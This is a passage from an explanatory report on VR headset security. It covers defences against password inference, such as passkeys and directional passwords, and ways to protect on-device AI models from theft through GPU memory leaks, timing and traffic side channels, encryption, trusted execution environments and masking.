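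People also tended to choose the same directions. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, and ten equally popular directions would give 3.32 bits. The measured entropy for each of the six places in the password was between 2.18 and 2.77 bits, for a total of 15.18. If choices in different places were independent, that would be equivalent to about 37,000 equally likely passwords, compared with one million possible ones. But a group of only 22 people makes choices look more predictable than they are. Even the random PINs had a measured entropy of only 2.99 to 3.17 bits per digit.

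Huang and colleagues didn't test the method against keystroke inference, and they say they didn't measure its resistance to observation. An earlier version with eight directions had resisted observers, but it used different virtual places. The user starts facing a random direction in each place, so the same password requires different movements each time. The defence depends heavily on this random start, because neighbouring directions are 36 degrees apart and turning that far is much easier to detect than aiming at the next key. The study therefore supports directional passwords as a memory aid, but not yet as protection against side channels.

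### Logging in without typing

A passkey is a cryptographic key that a device stores and uses to prove the user's identity to a website. The user approves the login, for example with an iris scan, instead of typing a password, so an attacker can't recover the password from head movements, controller clicks or GPU load. This makes passkeys the broadest protection for online accounts, although this conclusion is based on how they work, not on an experiment with headsets.

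Some people approve a passkey by typing the headset's passcode. That passcode can still leak, but it is useful mainly to someone who can also get physical access to the headset.

Approving the login on a phone also keeps the password off the headset, but the user may have to lift the headset or look at the phone through its cameras. A one-time code typed on the headset is safer than a reusable password because it soon expires. None of these methods protects private messages or card numbers that people type after logging in.

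### Movement as a login method

Some researchers want to use a headset's motion data to identify the wearer. Miami University's *Your head movement could secure your VR headset, Miami researcher says* describes a project by the computer scientist Xianglong Feng to check continuously that the wearer is the headset's owner. An ordinary login doesn't help if someone else puts on an unlocked headset. Feng's software would detect the new wearer by differences in head and eye movement, using sensors that most headsets already have.

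The university calls these patterns impossible to fake but gives no accuracy figures, and the project is still in development. Nair's results make it plausible that the method could recognise an owner, but the same ability threatens people who want to stay anonymous. People also can't replace their way of moving as they would a stolen password.

Blocking or disguising motion data would make it harder for ordinary apps to offer movement-based login. The headset's own software could still offer it, because it has the original sensor readings. It could confirm to an app that the owner is still wearing the headset without sharing any movement data.

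### Catching misuse afterwards

A headset could also monitor apps for signs of spying. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for apps that repeatedly read performance counters or create unusual contention. Son and colleagues suggest monitoring requests to the profiler and warning the user on the display. They expect this to need little processing, because their attack takes only one reading a second.

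False alarms are a bigger problem for ordinary counters than for the profiler. A well-designed game may check its frame rate many times a second so it can simplify the scene when rendering slows down. If one app in 1,000 were malicious, a detector that caught it but also flagged 1% of honest apps would raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 apps, ten of them false. A game that starts a profiler for the whole GPU and leaves it running after the game closes is much more suspicious. Neither group of researchers built and tested a detector, so the real error rates are unknown, as is how much processing one would need.

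App-store review could catch the same behaviour before anyone installs the app. Review is less useful against motion attacks, because almost every immersive app reads head movement and many send it to a server for legitimate reasons. Reviewers would have to find out what the developer later does with the data. Store review also doesn't cover malicious websites or apps from outside the store.

A warning helps only if the user can act on it. Nearly every immersive app reads motion sensors, so people would soon ignore a message saying that an app is doing so. A message that a particular game is still measuring the GPU after the user has closed it, with a button to stop the measurement, would be more useful.

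### What each defence covers

The table includes proposals that researchers haven't tested, and the entries for those rest on how each attack works.

| Defence | What it can protect against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Apps that want optional data, such as hand or eye tracking | Head movement, and signals that an attacker measures from outside |
| Counters only for the app in use | Background apps that read counters | Gaze inference inside the app in use, motion sensors and outside signals |
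| No motion data during password entry | Apps and web pages that read head or controller movement | Performance counters, cameras, Wi-Fi, clicks and infrared light, as well as speech and health data at other times |
| Profilers only for developers | Apps that measure the whole GPU | An app's own frame times, motion sensors and outside signals |
| Slower or noisier avatar data | Other users who infer typing from an avatar's fingers | Malware that reads the original data, and slow aiming movements if updates remain frequent enough |
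| Noise in the GPU load | Recognition of apps and virtual objects | Motion sensors and most outside signals |
| Shuffled keys | Attacks that match movement, clicks, Wi-Fi or infrared light to known key positions | Speech, health and activity, as well as typing on ordinary keyboards |
| VRSafe | Cameras that record password entry, and possibly other ways of detecting key presses | Messages, speech and activity, as well as passwords that an attacker can test without limit |
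| Directional passwords | Easily guessed PINs, and possibly observation | Keystroke inference remains untested, and other typing stays exposed |
| Passkeys or login on another device | Theft of account passwords through any signal from typing on the headset | The headset's own passcode, messages, card numbers, speech, health and activity |
| Misuse detection and store review | Apps that use counters or profilers in unusual ways | Apps that misuse ordinary motion data, and signals that an attacker measures from outside |

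## Securing AI models that run on a headset

A company that puts a neural network in a headset gives a copy to every customer, including those who may try to steal it. Protecting the model's weights is a different problem from protecting the wearer's data, and few methods do both.

### Which models run on a headset, and where

Headsets use neural networks for basic functions. Quest headsets find the wearer's hands by analysing camera images, often with machine learning, according to Meta's *Hands Technology*. The Quest 3 and 3S also run models that track controllers, estimate depth and interpret the room, according to Meta's *ExecuTorch Adoption in Reality Labs* (2025).

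Apps can also include their own models. Meta's *Unity Inference Engine*, a developer guide updated in July 2026, covers object detection, image segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object) and chat with small language models. A chat reply takes 1 to 5 seconds if the app lets the picture freeze, or 5 to 15 seconds if it spreads the computation over time to keep the picture smooth.

According to Apple (2025), the Vision Pro's Neural Engine processor helps create the wearer's Persona and turn flat photos into 3D scenes. Apps can also use a language model that runs on the headset. Samsung's Galaxy XR tracks the wearer's eyes and face, and Samsung credits the headset's AI features to the Hexagon, a neural processor made by Qualcomm.

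Speech recognition and assistants often depend on a server. Meta's *AI Building Blocks*, a toolkit for Quest apps, offers object detection on the headset or in the cloud, but uses cloud models to transcribe speech. Qualcomm's *The Samsung Galaxy XR is Here* (2025) advertises "on-device Google Gemini support", which may just mean that the assistant is available on the headset, not that its model runs there.

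| Headset | Models | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Quest 3 and 3S | Built-in tracking and room recognition | Not stated in Meta's announcement |
| Quest | Models that apps run through Unity | Main processor or GPU, as the developer chooses |
| Vision Pro (2025) | Personas and 3D photos | Neural Engine |
| Vision Pro (2025) | Models in apps | Neural Engine or GPU |
| Galaxy XR | Samsung's AI features | Hexagon neural processor |

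A leak from the GPU may not affect a model that runs on another processor, and a headset's specifications don't always make clear which processor a model uses. The M5 chip in the 2025 Vision Pro has a Neural Engine, but Apple (2025) also put a small AI accelerator in each core of its GPU. Two apps on the same headset could therefore expose their models in different ways. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon Reality Elite Platform*, a brief for the successor to the Galaxy XR's chip, lists the Hexagon, the GPU and the main processor as hardware for AI, along with separate circuits for computer vision.

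### What an owner loses when a model leaks

The weights are usually the most valuable part of a model because they contain the results of its training. Someone who steals the weights and the architecture can run a copy immediately, without collecting any data. Mohammadi and colleagues put the cost of training the largest language models at over $100 million. A hand-tracking model would cost far less, but a competitor would still need many labelled images of hands to train one.

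The architecture and hyperparameters are much less useful to a thief than the weights, because the thief would still have to train the model. A good design can save a competitor months of experiments, but there is little to gain from stealing one that is already public. Several of the language models that Meta lists for Quest apps are public, including their weights, so only an app's own changes to them would be worth stealing.

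A stolen model also makes it easier to find inputs that fool the original. With the weights, an attacker can calculate which small changes to an image are most likely to cause a wrong answer, and test thousands of images without touching the victim's device. With only the architecture, the attacker has to train a substitute, and images that fool the substitute may not fool the original. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) gives the example of slightly altered lane markings that confuse a self-driving car. On a headset, a printed pattern might make an app mislabel an object in the room.

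Stealing a model can also harm the people whose data trained it. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that models sometimes retain parts of their training data, especially when trained on small, sensitive datasets. A thief might be able to work out whether a particular person's medical record was in that data.

### Private from the server, but not from other apps

Meta's guide lists "full privacy" as a benefit of running models on the headset, because camera images never leave the device. This protects the images from a company's servers and from anyone who breaks into those servers, but not from other software on the headset, which shares the same processors and memory.

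Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found a flaw, called LeftoverLocals, that let one program read data another had left behind in a GPU's local memory. Programs use this small, fast memory, typically 16 to 64 kilobytes for each group of processing cores, to keep numbers they need repeatedly. GPUs usually finish a short task for one program before starting a task for the next, and the affected GPUs did not clear local memory in between.

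Because the attacker read the data directly, LeftoverLocals was an ordinary security flaw, not a side channel, which made it much easier to fix.

The researchers demonstrated the flaw on an AMD desktop GPU running a chatbot with about seven billion weights. The GPU leaked about 181 megabytes for each question the user asked. An attacker could use this data to recognise which public model the chatbot used, though not to copy the model itself. The attacker could then download that model and combine its weights with the leaked data to work out the chatbot's answer. Knowing which model a chatbot uses can therefore help an attacker steal private data, even when the model's design and weights are public.

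Sorensen and Khlaaf showed an example in which most of the chatbot's answer was readable. Errors included missing and repeated words, and "Facebook" in place of another name. They didn't measure accuracy over many conversations. They also replaced one calculation in the chatbot's software with their own version, which they considered closer to normal GPU programming. They say a more complicated attack would work on the original software, but didn't demonstrate one.

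The researchers found the flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and Google found it in some from Imagination. They didn't test any headsets. The closest devices were a MacBook Air with the M2 chip, which the earlier Vision Pro also used, and two phones with Qualcomm chips. Some headsets therefore plausibly had the flaw, but the operating system also affects whether an attacker could use it. On phones, the researchers could read another app's GPU memory only when the two apps ran side by side or the user switched quickly between them. Headsets that display several apps at once might meet that condition more often.

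### Clearing or dividing GPU memory

Sorensen and Khlaaf recommend that GPUs clear their local memory after each task, before another program can use it. One AMD driver already cleared the memory, but did so as a separate task, so an attacker's program could run before it.

App developers can also clear the memory in their own code, but this is difficult because much of the GPU code in an AI app comes from libraries they didn't write. The compiler, which translates the code for the GPU, may also delete the clearing instructions because nothing later in the program uses the result.

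By February 2024, Apple had confirmed fixes in its M3 and A17 chips, Qualcomm had patched some devices, and AMD was still looking for a solution. The M2 laptop was still vulnerable when the researchers retested it in January 2024. The M5 in the newer Vision Pro came after the M3, so it probably has the fix.

Clearing memory takes some time, but the researchers didn't measure how much. Nvidia and Intel GPUs already appeared to do it, which suggests that the delay is acceptable. Some cloud systems instead give each customer a separate part of the GPU. On a headset, that would leave less of the GPU for drawing the scene.

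Either method can hide the leftover data, including inputs and weights, but it does not change how long the model runs, how much power it uses or how much it slows other programs.

### Encrypting the model file

An unencrypted model file is easy to copy. SecuRing, a security firm, explains in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* that someone can extract such a file from an iPhone app and, with some work, use it in another. To prevent this, Apple lets developers encrypt a model when they build the app, as *Encrypting a Model in Your App* describes. Meta's guide for Quest developers covers compressing models and making them load faster, but not encrypting them.

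Encryption protects a model file in storage and during download. But the processor can't do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted weights, so the headset has to decrypt the model before running it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of phone apps, presents a tool that looks for decrypted models in a running app's memory. In the study's threat model, the attacker owns the phone, as a dishonest customer would own the headset.

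Encrypting the stored model doesn't change the load it creates. After decryption, the processor still has to fetch every weight from memory and do the same number of multiplications, so the model keeps it busy for just as long and slows other apps by just as much.

Encrypting the headset's main memory, which Qualcomm's newer chip can do, has a similar limit. It prevents someone who taps the memory chips from reading the weights, but not from measuring how much data passes between the memory and the processor, and when.

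File encryption should mainly slow down loading, because the headset can decrypt a model once and use it many times. Memory encryption adds work whenever the processor fetches data, although dedicated circuits can do most of that work.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a part of the hardware that keeps its code and data secret even from the device's operating system. It can protect the key to an encrypted model, the model itself while it runs, or both.

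Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* describes a system for Samsung devices that keeps one of the model's keys in a protected program. When an app requests the model, a separate service checks that the app is on an approved list. The protected program computes the decryption key, and the service decrypts the model and passes it to the AI hardware. This makes the model hard to copy from storage, but the decrypted weights are still handled outside the protected program, so their safety depends on the service and the AI hardware. It is unclear whether Samsung offers this system on the Galaxy XR.

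Qualcomm's brief lists several chip features for isolating sensitive code, including TrustZone, a protected mode of the main processor. Headset makers don't necessarily use these features for AI models.

Running the whole model in a protected area would also hide its weights and inputs from other apps. But if the protection covers only the main processor, the model may lose access to the faster GPU or neural processor. How much the model slows down therefore depends on whether the chip can protect those processors too.

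A trusted execution environment and encrypted memory don't necessarily hide a model's size. Shrivastava and Sarangi assume that the chip has both, but their attacker can still infer the model's architecture from the amount and timing of memory traffic.

### Hiding a model's timing and memory traffic

The simplest way to stop running time from revealing a model is to make every model take as long as the slowest, but this wastes a lot of time. If one model needs 2 milliseconds and another needs 12, both would take 12, which is most of the 14 or so milliseconds available for each frame at 72 frames a second.

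Another defence adds dummy memory traffic, but an attacker may be able to subtract it. In an example from Shrivastava and Sarangi, the first layer of an image-recognition model reads 150,528 values and the defence adds an average of 22,400, so the total averages 172,928 over many runs. An attacker who learns the average padding, perhaps from an employee of the chip maker, can subtract it to find the layer's true size. Shrivastava and Sarangi report breaking six earlier defences with this and related methods in at most 60,000 runs.

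NeuroPlug, their own defence, compresses the data before adding the padding. The traffic that an attacker measures is then

Y = CX + N

where X is the true size, C is the fraction left after compression and N is the padding. C depends on the model and its data, so the chip maker doesn't know it and can't leak it. In the networks they studied, compression reduced the data by a factor of between 1.5 and 40. If an attacker managed to remove the padding and was left with 100 kilobytes, the original could be anything from 150 kilobytes to 4 megabytes.

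NeuroPlug also packs the data into blocks of equal size and gives the chip the same amount of time to process each one. A partly empty block therefore takes as long as a full one, so its timing doesn't reveal how much real data it contains.

The researchers estimate that an attacker would have to consider about 10^70 possible designs for the image model VGG16, compared with 10^26 if the defence used the same padding without compression. Compression therefore increases the number of designs by a factor of 10^44, not the 10^70 given in their introduction. Even 10^26 designs are too many to search, because checking each one means training a network with it. When the researchers simulated an attack, the attacker's best nine designs were 10% to 20% accurate on a task with ten categories, while the original was about 90% accurate.

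The traffic still contained some information about the model. The researchers measured this using mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. The score was 0.436 with NeuroPlug, 0.846 with DNNCloak, its closest rival, and 0.234 for random data. NeuroPlug therefore leaked much less than DNNCloak, but by this measure the researchers were too generous in describing its leak as very similar to random data.

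The researchers tested NeuroPlug's speed and security in simulations, not on a finished AI chip. They report that it is 15% faster than DNNCloak and describe its slowdown compared with an unprotected chip as minimal. The additional circuits would take up about 1.6 square millimetres, or 29% of the area of their example accelerator, and consume about 130 milliwatts.

With NeuroPlug, an attacker can still tell that a model has skip connections, which carry data past one or more layers, but would have difficulty telling where they start. The design also doesn't address leaks through power use, heat or radio emissions. Because it requires new hardware, headset owners couldn't get it through a software update.

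### Masking calculations with random values

The attacks that recovered weights from a chip's radiation depended on the chip using the same weights repeatedly. Masking splits each secret number into random parts. To multiply a weight of 7 by an input of 3, for example, the chip might pick the random number 5 and split the weight into 5 and 2. It calculates 5 × 3 = 15 and 2 × 3 = 6, then adds them to get 21. It picks a different random number next time, so the radiation from either multiplication alone doesn't reveal the weight.

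Masking, which splits each value into random shares, at least doubles the number of multiplications, and some other steps in a neural network are harder to split. Kurian and colleagues note that masking can offer formal security guarantees but needs extensive hardware changes. The owner of an existing chip such as Google's Edge TPU can't make those changes.

*No TPU Left Behind* proposes a substitute that works on the Edge TPU as sold. The developer trains several versions of each layer, with different weights that do the same job, and the device picks a version of each layer at random every time the model runs. Two versions of each of ten layers give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. An attacker who averages many recordings therefore mixes signals from different weights.

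The researchers measured leakage with a standard test that compares recordings for a fixed input with recordings for random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as evidence of a leak. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, using two versions of each layer cut the highest score in the second layer from 312 to 101. By the test's formula, an attacker would need about 9.5 times as many recordings to reach the original score. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152, because much of its leakage comes from the input.

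With eight versions that differed more strongly, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, and the first layer's highest score was 42. But this test used 20,000 recordings and the earlier one used 100,000, so the scores are not directly comparable. If nothing else changed, five times as many recordings would raise a score by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of 5), so a 4.5 would become about 10. An attacker who collected more recordings might therefore still detect a leak. The researchers didn't try to steal the weights from a protected model, which would have been a more direct test.

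The defence reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points but made the models 2.6 to 5.6 times slower. The Edge TPU can't skip unneeded versions, so in some layers it has to run all of them and multiply the unwanted results by zero.

Protecting even part of a model slowed it considerably. When the researchers used three versions of just the first two layers of the larger EfficientNet, each run took 62 milliseconds instead of 19.5. At 72 frames a second, 62 milliseconds is more than four frames. That might be acceptable for an app that occasionally labels an object, but it would be too slow for hand tracking.

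This defence protects a model's weights but not its inputs, so on a headset it would make the company's model harder to steal without making the wearer's camera images any safer.

### Keeping the model on a server

A company can also protect a valuable model by running it on a server instead of the headset. The customer then has no copy to extract, and other apps on the headset can't measure the model's load. However, the model may still leak if other programs share the server's hardware, and the wearer's data has to leave the headset.

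Apple tries to limit that second risk. Its Apple Intelligence features can send more complex requests from the Vision Pro to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple says these servers use the data only to answer the request, don't store it and don't give the company access to it.

Sending data to a server also takes time and requires a connection, so it suits a chatbot better than hand tracking. An app could use both approaches, for example by running a public object-detection model on the headset and sending only the names of the objects it detects to a more valuable model on a server. The camera images would then stay on the headset, although a list of objects in someone's home can still be sensitive.
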